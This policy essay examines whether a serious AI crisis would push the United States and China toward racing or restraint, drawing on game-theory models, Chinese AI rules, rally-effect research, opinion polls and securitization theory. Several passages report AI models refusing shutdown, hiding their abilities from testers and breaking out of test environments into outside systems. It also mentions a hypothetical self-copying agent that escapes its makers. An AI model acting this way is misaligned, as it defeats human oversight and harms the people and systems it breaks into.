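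Tan concludes instead that a warning shot, in the form of a limited disaster, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Tan's model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI, and a failure ruins both regardless of who deployed it. Each country therefore faces the same loss from failure whether it goes first or second, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two options. Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and would cause each country a loss of 100 if it failed. By Tan's formulas, competition leads a country to deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, while a planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until it was worth 62.5. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 would not change the 12.5 threshold.

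This depends on the assumption that holding back does not make a country safer, since its rival will deploy anyway. In the worked example above, however, each country that holds back removes some danger for both. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way. In a RAND Corporation model that Tan discusses, countries choose before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

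Tan's cancellation also requires the harm to fall equally on everyone, and in many plausible AI crises it would not. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the careless developer suffers the consequences. In Tan's analysis, a cost that falls only on the deploying side does not cancel, and it makes that side wait longer to deploy. If an American company's AI wrecked American hospitals, the United States would have a reason to restrain its developers whatever China did. The case for unilateral rules may therefore be stronger after a domestic accident than after a disaster that threatens the whole world.

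Even when both countries prefer mutual restraint, verification may not be enough. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint when one side learns that the other is close. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement relying only on verification becomes unstable if governments think one party might suddenly break it and gamble on a decisive advantage.

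In some models, countries mostly fear each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while the harm from badly controlled AI lies in the future. A serious AI accident would make that harm seem less distant. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma altogether. They think its supporters overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

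Scholars of international relations call this last problem a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and the second state's response leaves both worse off. On 13 September 2026, for example, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Americans who saw these models as a defence against China could easily read China's response as a new threat.

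### Whether China would restrain its developers

Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't" pause could mean that Beijing won't regulate its developers, that it won't slow them down, or that it is already racing for superintelligence, and the evidence for each is different.

China already regulates AI. In May 2026, its cyberspace regulator issued joint guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation. Thorbecke calls the existing Chinese rules burdensome and argues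 that Washington can no longer convincingly use China as an excuse for inaction.

Chinese officials also take loss of control seriously, at least on paper. On 14 September 2026, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI safety framework under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether this could outrun human control. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

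TC260 lists reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last item closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July. If the committee meant that break-in, an American incident entered a Chinese policy document within two months, which supports the idea that a crisis in one country can make AI seem more dangerous in the other.

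However, the framework is not binding. In an interview that 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, said it is guidance, though regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. TC260 also names promoting innovation as the first priority.

Chinese statements about slowing AI development have been mostly hostile. Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War" tactic. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Others in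 the industry sound more worried. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

It is harder to tell whether China is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and China's habit of giving away the weights of its best models fits that view. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. But Alibaba has openly made superintelligence a goal. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along with self-improving AI than many in the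 West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it.

The public evidence therefore gives good reason to expect Beijing to tighten safety rules after a serious AI crisis, but much less reason to expect it to slow its developers while American developers kept going. It might slow them if the United States offered to slow down too, but Washington has not made that offer.

American policy could also affect how China responds. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain and accuses unnamed countries of using them to hold back others' development. If the United States responded to a crisis with tighter chip controls and a crash AI programme, Chinese leaders would have more reason to fear being left behind. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might then feel compelled to join a race it had not been running.

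## How publics react to foreign threats

A president could more easily persuade Congress to back either a crash AI programme or strict rules for developers if the public had just rallied behind the White House. Political scientists have studied this rally effect for more than fifty years, and it is less dependable than commonly assumed.

### Mueller's conditions for a rally

John Mueller introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" to political science. Mueller (1970), in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*, analysed some 300 Gallup polls from 1945 to January 1969 that asked Americans whether they approved of the president's job performance. He counted an event as a possible cause of a rally only if it was international, involved the United States and especially the president directly, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He therefore included sudden invasions but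 not gradual troop build-ups. He left out domestic shocks such as riots and scandals because they are as likely to divide people as to unite them.

The events did not have to be hostile. Mueller counted summits with Soviet leaders and the launch of Sputnik, and later researchers added the 1963 agreement on a partial nuclear test ban. In principle, a president might gain from either an AI agreement with Beijing or a confrontation.

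Mueller expected each rally to fade, so the model included the time since the last such event. It also accounted for unemployment, war and the president's time in office. Time in office helps explain why President Kennedy's approval peaked after the Bay of Pigs, a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Some people thought there was something special about the crisis, but Mueller pointed out that Kennedy was also new to the job, when presidents tend to be popular anyway.

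### How big rallies are and how long they last

*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reports that President Carter's approval rating rose 26 points after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and George W. Bush's rose 39 points after 9/11. RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026) traces the rise in George H. W. Bush's approval during the Gulf War. The table shows these and three other cases. The figures come from Gallup, except those for 2026, which are a New York Times polling average.

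| Event | Approval before | Approval after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 72% | 84% | +12 |
| Embassy seizure in Tehran, 1979 | 32% | 58% | +26 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 64% | 89% | +25 |
| 9/11 attacks, 2001 | 51% | 90% | +39 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 58% | 71% | +13 |
| War with Iran, 2026 | 41% | 39% | −2 |

George W. Bush's approval rating was 51 percent in the Gallup poll that ended the day before the 9/11 attacks. It reached 86 percent within a week and 90 percent about a week later, the highest Gallup has recorded for any president. Franklin Roosevelt's rating rose less after Pearl Harbor, partly because he was already popular and had fewer people left to win over. Bush's rally also lasted unusually long. About two-thirds of Americans still approved of him a year later. The invasion of Iraq briefly raised his rating again in 2003, and it didn't return to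 about 50 percent until that autumn.

Other presidents lost their gains sooner. Carter's approval had already fallen to 43 percent when an attempt to rescue the hostages failed in April 1980, and it was 31 percent by June, according to Connecticut Public's *The longer the Iran war goes, the worse it could be* (2026). George H. W. Bush lost re-election twenty months after his approval reached 89 percent.

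Large rallies are also rare. *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events* (Morris, 2026) found that only three conflicts clearly raised net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) by ten points or more: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq war (17). These do not include the surge after 9/11, which came before the war in Afghanistan began.

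### Patriotism or a silent opposition

One explanation for rallies is patriotism. People feel that the nation is under attack and support the president as its representative. The political scientist Richard Brody developed another explanation, in which opposition leaders stop criticising the president in a crisis, often because the White House has most of the information. The news then carries mostly favourable opinions, and the public follows them.

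The best-known cases fit both explanations, patriotism and the backing of political leaders. After the Bay of Pigs, Americans may have supported Kennedy out of patriotism, but former President Eisenhower, a Republican, had also urged them to support him. After 9/11, many Americans flew flags, and only one member of Congress voted against authorising force.

A survey of the same people in 2000 and 2002 offers some evidence that patriotism explains why people rally. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, describes an analysis by Ladd, who found that Bush's ratings rose significantly among people who knew little about politics, whatever their views on defence. Better-informed people rallied less, and their reaction depended on whether they agreed with him about defence. People who pay little attention to politics are presumably the least likely to notice what opposition leaders say,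 so patriotism seems the better explanation for their reaction. Still, even they may have noticed that almost nobody on television was attacking the president.

The opposition did criticise the 2026 war with Iran, and President Trump's approval did not rise. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader. Trump's approval was 41 percent just before the attack and 39 percent on 7 April. Ipsos' *President Trump's stable wartime approval ratings* reports no significant movement in various demographic groups across three polls, taken before the war, just after the first strikes and about three weeks in. Georgetown School of Foreign Service's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran* explains that rallies need the president's account of events to dominate and political leaders to support it across party lines. Erin Hurley, a professor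 there, adds that both Bushes spent months preparing the public for war with Iraq, while the Trump administration did not prepare the public for this war.

But an explanation based on patriotism could also account for the lack of a rally, because Iran had not just attacked the United States. A polling analyst at Quinnipiac University told The Washington Times (2026) that there was "no perceived imminent threat like when the World Trade Towers were knocked down". Ramsay and Gallagher also caution that tariffs and violent immigration enforcement were hurting Trump's popularity at the time, so nobody can isolate the war's effect.

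### Support for a leader and support for a policy

A rally in support for a president does not show which policies the public will accept. *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) found that 90 percent of Americans approved of Bush's performance in the months after 9/11. Support was 85 percent for tougher visa rules, 72 percent for more military action even if it meant significant American casualties, and only 29 percent for putting Arabs and Arab Americans under special government surveillance.

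A president may also have to persuade people that a policy addresses the original threat. About three-quarters of Americans supported the Iraq war, although Iraq had not carried out the 9/11 attacks. Gershkoff and Kushner attribute this support mainly to the Bush administration's success in linking Saddam Hussein to terrorism and al Qaeda. They think patriotism may have helped but could not alone explain such high support. An American president could similarly try to link China to an AI crisis, even if the evidence pointed to another cause.

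People can also recognise a threat but reject the proposed response. At the start of the Iran war, 61 percent of Americans told Fox News that Iran was a real national security threat, but only half approved of the military action. In a CNN poll, 54 percent expected the action to make Iran more of a threat. Support for the war then fell to 31 percent in YouGov's polls by 20 April. Similarly, an American could regard Chinese AI as dangerous and still think a race would increase the danger.

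### Threat and anxiety after 9/11

The same survey by Huddy and colleagues shows that fear can push people in different directions. They interviewed 1,549 adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002, about 100 a week, and 52 percent of the people they reached agreed to take part. They measured "perceived threat" mainly by asking how concerned people were about another attack on the country, and "anxiety" mainly by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

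Threat was much more common. About 86 percent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but only about 18 percent said the attacks had shaken their own sense of safety a great deal. The two reactions were correlated (0.57) but had different political effects. The table shows the estimated difference, in percentage points, in the chance of supporting each policy between people near the top and people near the bottom of each scale. The estimates are for a politically moderate, independent white man who was average in other respects.

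| View | High rather than low threat | High rather than low anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of Bush | +10 | −8 |
| Wants more military action despite casualties | +21 | −14 |
| Wants the US to lead in solving world problems | +24 | −14 |
| Wants special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
| Wants extra security checks on Arab visitors | +19 | +11 (not significant) |
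| Wants tougher visa rules | +19 | −5 (not significant) |

Perceived threat increased support for everything in the table. Anxiety reduced support for military action and for an active role abroad but had no clear effect on support for surveillance. Huddy and colleagues argue that anxious people want to avoid danger and that a war might provoke another attack on them, while most Americans expected surveillance to affect somebody else.

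Because this was a survey, not an experiment, it cannot prove that fear caused these opinions. The questions about emotions mentioned both the attacks and the American response, so people who disliked Bush's policies might have been anxious about the response. To check this, Huddy and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again in October 2002, with emotion questions that mentioned only anti-American terrorists. The answers matched the earlier ones fairly well, and anxious people were again more likely to oppose a war, this time in Iraq.

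The survey also found that anxious people watched slightly more television news but knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden. Perceived threat and anxiety declined until about the New Year, but support for national security policies did not change over the five months of the survey. A policy can therefore keep its support after the fear that helped create it has begun to fade.

Anger also seems to affect how people react to threats. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* describes three experiments from 2025 with 2,395 people, in which anger was the main cause of changes in political attitudes after terrorism. The changes were fairly narrow, so an attack won't necessarily make people more hawkish on every issue.

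### Rallies in a polarised country

Rallies depend partly on people supporting a president from the other party, which Americans have become less willing to do. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) describes an experiment before the 2024 election in which 4,000 Americans imagined a foreign crisis under President Harris or President Trump. They tended to approve of their own party's president and disapprove of the other party's, even when the policy was the same.

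Past crises brought the parties closer together, but only briefly. In 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the president narrowed during security crises. Half of that effect had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later. Members of Congress also used to speak about a foreign adversary in less partisan terms during a crisis, but they no longer do.

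An experiment in June 2019 tested whether a warning about China could unite Republicans and Democrats. Some of its 2,500 participants read an intelligence summary that mentioned China's ability to disrupt American power grids through cyberattacks. Among participants who read nothing, Republicans and Democrats differed in how threatening they found China. That gap was about a third as large among those whose summary came from nonpartisan experts, and twice as large among those whose summary came from the Trump administration.

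Researchers ran a similar experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and this time it made little difference who gave the warning, probably because both parties had come to see China as a threat by then. Warnings from Biden, Trump and nonpartisan experts each increased support in both parties for military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries. The warnings did not reduce the dislike between Democrats and Republicans.

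This is probably the most useful evidence here for an AI crisis, because it concerns China and includes policies similar to those a government might choose. Limits on scientific exchange count as foreign-targeted restrictions, and financial help would count as acceleration if it went to AI companies. Myrick also lists sanctions and investment in technological competition among the areas where the parties in Congress still cooperate. A president might therefore win support for such measures without becoming more popular. But the participants had read a short text rather than lived through a disaster, and the researchers did not ask about safety rules for American companies.

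COVID-19 was a disaster that came from abroad without an enemy to fight. In Gallup's polls, Trump's approval rose from 44 to 49 percent in March 2020, then fell to 43 percent by mid-April. Several European leaders and American state governors gained far more. In April, 66 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more worried about states lifting restrictions too soon than too late. Pew also found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 66 percent in March to 73 percent by the summer. The public thus accepted severe rules at home while becoming more hostile to China, although the rules soon became a partisan issue.

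### Applying this evidence to an AI crisis

None of these studies involved an AI disaster, so what they suggest about one is inference.

If a foreign state used AI to attack the power grid, the attack would meet all of Mueller's conditions. If an American company's AI agent wiped hospital records by mistake, the event would be domestic, and analysts would have little reason to expect a rally. An AI system that escaped from an American laboratory and spread abroad would fall in between. The event would be international and dramatic, but an American company would be responsible, and opposition politicians would have good reason to ask why the president had not regulated it.

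An incident without an obvious attacker might also leave people more anxious than angry, because anger needs a target. After 9/11, anxious people opposed policies that seemed likely to put them in danger. If AI itself had caused the harm, anxious people might see faster AI development as such a policy. They might see testing rules as more like surveillance, a precaution that mainly burdens others. But people who believed that China would use any delay to build a dangerous lead could draw the opposite conclusion.

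If the government were slow to blame a foreign state for an attack, the public would probably rally less strongly against that state. Bush's approval peaked within two weeks of 9/11, whereas the US government took weeks or months to formally accuse foreign states of the Sony, SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange hacks. By then, the opposition might have blamed the administration or the developer, and many people might have settled on an explanation. A late accusation could still help a president who wanted to restrict Chinese technology, since the 2023 experiment found support in both parties for tougher policies towards China even without an attack.

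## What surveys show about AI safety and beating China

The 2023 experiment that found support in both parties for tougher policies towards China did not cover safety rules for American AI companies, but pollsters have asked about such rules many times. Most Americans want them even if AI develops more slowly, and most also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Pollsters less often ask people to choose between safety and staying ahead, and when they do, the majority for safety depends heavily on how they describe the choice.

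### Polls that make people choose

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States competitive in technology, so it probably wasn't hoping for this result.

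Gallup's question did not mention China, but a Fox News question in December 2025 did. About 8 in 10 registered voters still preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But few people are against being careful, and the question doesn't seem to have mentioned any downside to the careful option.

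In March 2026, the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43 percent saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33 percent chose strict regulation and 23 percent were not sure. Among those who picked a side, the split was about 57 to 43, a much narrower margin than Gallup's or Fox's. Oddly, Republicans (48 percent) were a little more likely than Democrats (42 percent) to see limited regulation as the bigger risk.

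A month later, the polling firm Change Research found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told it could mean losing the American lead to China. Swartz (2026) describes the result in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

The largest margins come from questions in which the alternative is weak. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, gave likely voters a series of choices that included the arguments against regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and preferred such standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, they chose the ban by 63 to 17 percent. Few politicians in either party defend having no rules, so the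 first and last results are a poor guide to the arguments Congress would have after a crisis.

Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have found similar majorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

| Poll | When and whom | For safety or rules | For speed or fewer rules |
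|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025, adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025, registered voters | Careful approach to manage risks: about 80% | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Napolitan News Service | 9–10 March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation is the bigger risk: 43% | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk: 33% |
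| Change Research, in Swartz | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if China might take the lead: a majority | A minority |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Require independent standards even if AI develops more slowly: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |

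These polls differ in their samples, wording and answer options, so we can't tell exactly how many percentage points mentioning China shifts the results. Still, none of them found that more people favored speed than safety.

### How much Americans want to win

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69 percent told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that staying ahead of China was important. Neither figure measures how people rank that goal against safety.

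In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could rate every goal highly, but the results suggest that the race with China matters less to most Americans than to Bessent.

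*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that, in the same poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control, workers and innovation but differed more over competition with other countries. After a crisis, a president who called for acceleration to beat China might therefore find it harder to win over both parties than one who promised to keep AI under human control.

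Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36 percent of Americans believed China was more advanced in AI, although the best American models were ahead on public measurements. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 22 percent thought the United States was falling behind other countries in AI, while 12 percent thought it was pulling ahead. A crisis that seemed to confirm that the United States was behind could make the race feel more urgent.

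Americans already think of AI weapons as a race. Gallup found that support for American AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. If a crisis made AI look like a weapon, more people might think of AI in general this way.

Distrust of Beijing could have a similar effect. America's New Majority Project, a conservative pollster, found that 74 percent of Americans, and 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development. So a voter might want AI development to slow down and still agree with Bessent that China would not slow down.

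Restricting foreign access to American AI and the technology behind it is popular too. Axios (2024) reported that 62 percent of adults supported a ban on exporting AI products to hostile countries, in a December 2024 poll by Morning Consult for the industry group TechNet. Two months later, Morning Consult polled 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. ARI (2025) reported that 54 percent agreed that Elon Musk should help President Trump crack down on China's use of American technology to build better AI, while 32 percent disagreed. Some of those who disagreed were presumably objecting to Musk or Trump rather than to the crackdown.

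A government could therefore impose safety rules at home and restrictions on China together without obviously offending the majority.

### Before and after the July break-ins

The July 2026 disclosure that American companies' internal models had broken into outside organisations was a small natural test of how the public reacts to AI incidents. It doesn't seem to have changed the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast.

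That share was 63 percent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). On a similar question from YouGov (2026), it was 71 percent in early May and 63 percent between 25 and 27 July. In late September, after a public argument about whether to slow AI down, the AP-NORC figure was 64 percent, as Labow reports. Differences in question wording can easily move results by several points, so a small change in opinion might not show in these numbers, but a large one probably would.

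Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after the break-ins. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported in March 2026 that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 percent did. The larger change came before the break-ins, with the share rising from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Opposition to a new data centre in people's own communities did grow between March and September, from 65 to 72 percent, but electricity prices are a more likely reason than rogue AI.

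Other results from September suggest more alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The break-ins may have made people worry more about the dangers of AI without changing their views of its pace or everyday effects.

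Even after incidents in which AI agents had acted against their developers' wishes, Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. This matters because an attack by people would give the public someone to blame, possibly a foreign government.

None of these survey series asked people both before and after July to choose between AI safety and beating China. The break-ins killed nobody, so the public's calm reaction to them is weak evidence about how it would respond to a week without electricity.

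### Experiments on the China argument

To measure the effect of the China argument, a researcher would show it to a random group of people and compare their support for AI rules with everyone else's. Such experiments are hard to find, but America's New Majority Project did something similar. It asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. Support for policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent.

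This result is probably the best available hint of how far the argument can move people, but it may overstate the effect. Everyone heard the same argument, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster wanted. Respondents also didn't hear the other side's reply, which they would in a real debate. Still, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest option after thinking about China.

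*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in seven countries in which people judged hypothetical AI rules whose features varied at random. Those features did not include a message about China. Participants also said whether they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who thought AI was very risky were more likely to agree, while political ideology made no clear difference. If a crisis made AI seem riskier, support for regulation might rise in both China and the United States, though this correlation cannot prove it. Chinese participants may also have been reluctant to disagree with a policy their government already pursues.

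No study appears to have randomised whether an AI disaster is blamed on China or on an American company, and the cyberattack experiments described earlier did not test this. A researcher could describe the same blackout to everyone, tell half of them that Chinese hackers caused it and the other half that an American company's model malfunctioned, and then ask both groups about outside testing, subsidies for AI companies and chip controls. There also seems to be no comparable experiment with members of Congress or officials, who would decide on the response.

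### Why opinions might change in a crisis

Most people don't think much about AI policy. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters a few days later, only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues, though 27 percent thought it was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who have rarely had to defend an opinion can change it quickly when an attack makes the subject important.

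Voters would also listen to politicians after a crisis. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks that concern about AI is bipartisan and that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do." In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent Republicans and 39 percent neither. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of the issue. If leaders of both parties blamed China after an attack, many voters might accept a race they now reject. After 9/11, people who perceived a high threat were more willing to support military action. If the parties disagreed, AI could become as partisan as the COVID-19 rules did.

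The wording of a survey question partly frames the issue for respondents, as politicians and journalists would in a crisis. Rasmussen told voters that strict regulation might let China lead, while Gallup mentioned only that AI might develop more slowly. After a real attack, the public would not hear both options presented evenly. People might hear for a week that Chinese AI had caused a blackout in Ohio before anyone mentioned testing rules, or they might hear first that an American company had ignored its own engineers' warnings.

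The polls are also vague about what people would accept. Gallup did not ask which safety rules Americans wanted to maintain. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" might have in mind anything from a published checklist, which would reduce the US lead only a little, to a year's delay before each release, which could eliminate it.

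## How an issue becomes a security threat: securitization theory

After an AI crisis, politicians would promote competing descriptions of it, and the one that prevailed would make some responses look sensible and others reckless. International relations scholars study such contests through securitization theory, which describes how people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security*.

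### The working parts

A claim about danger can win acceptance even when it is false. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) gives the example of President George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Buzan and his colleagues therefore studied how people come to agree that something is a threat, rather than whether they are right.

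Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object". Theorists use this term for the thing to be protected, which is often a country but can also be an economy, a culture or the human species. The speaker asks an audience to accept both the claim and measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency spending, secrecy or detention without trial.

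Buzan and his co-authors compare calling something a security threat to making a promise or a bet, where "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted in E-International Relations). When a president calls AI a matter of national survival and the audience agrees, the government can take measures it could not take before.

A speech that calls an issue a security threat is only an attempt at securitization. The attempt succeeds when the audience accepts the claim and exceptional measures become legitimate, even if the government never uses them. Some researchers look for a change in policy instead, which is easier to observe, but nobody has settled how much change is enough.

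### One incident described in two ways

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the systems that process card payments, and Americans can't use their cards for nine days. Investigators find that unknown people built the agent from a Chinese open-weight model and ran it on rented servers in Virginia. The agent kept copying itself after its makers lost control of it. Everyone in Washington accepts these facts, but two senators describe them differently.

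| Part of the theory | AI threatens humanity | China's AI threatens the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A senator, supported by AI scientists | A senator, supported by the national security adviser |
| Claimed threat | AI agents that nobody can stop | Chinese models and the government that promotes them |
| Thing to be protected | Humanity | The United States |
| Audience | Congress, the public and other governments, especially China's | Congress and the public |
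| Measures that look reasonable | Compulsory tests for all developers, limits on agents that can copy themselves, a joint investigation with China | A ban on Chinese models, tighter chip controls, emergency money for American AI |

Someone who accepts the description on the left would find it sensible to send the investigators' logs to Chinese engineers, who may know how to stop the model. Someone who accepts the description on the right would see this as giving evidence to the enemy. The first person would see a six-month halt to new American agents as protection, while the second would see it as disarmament. Both senators could support a few measures, such as repairing the payment systems and guarding the weights of powerful models against theft.

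The senator who wants to protect humanity has a harder job than the one who blames China, who needs to persuade only Americans. Limits on American agents would do nothing about agents built elsewhere, so protecting humanity also requires Beijing's agreement.

### Why states neglect dangers to humanity

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, introduced the term macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to be protected is humanity or a large bloc of states. They and their colleagues had previously concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world. It is easier to find one for claims about a bloc. During the Cold War, leaders on both sides spoke of defending the free world or socialism, but defending a bloc still implies an enemy. Someone who wants the "free world" to win the AI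 race may sincerely hope to benefit everyone, but will recommend much the same policies as an American nationalist.

The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to the whole human species. Sears defended a doctoral dissertation on the question at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died five months later. The dissertation's abstract, which the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, describes three detailed cases: attempts to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. Sears also looked more briefly at other cases, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change.

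Sears found that success depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed. In each case, people who wanted to protect humanity argued with people who wanted to protect their nation. When those focused on the nation prevailed, governments put national power first, and "fear of 'the Other'" outweighed fear of the danger. The clearest failure was over the atomic bomb. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Other efforts at least partly succeeded, such as the agreements to protect the ozone layer and to ban biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban.

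According to Sears, three conditions decide which group prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have the influence and motive to make security claims, and what leaders believe about the threat. The balance of power in AI looks unstable, since a lead of a few months could easily change hands. Domestically, AI companies, security agencies and safety campaigners want different things. A crisis would probably change leaders' beliefs faster than the other two conditions. It could convince a president that AI is more dangerous than China, or that China is even more dangerous than he had thought.

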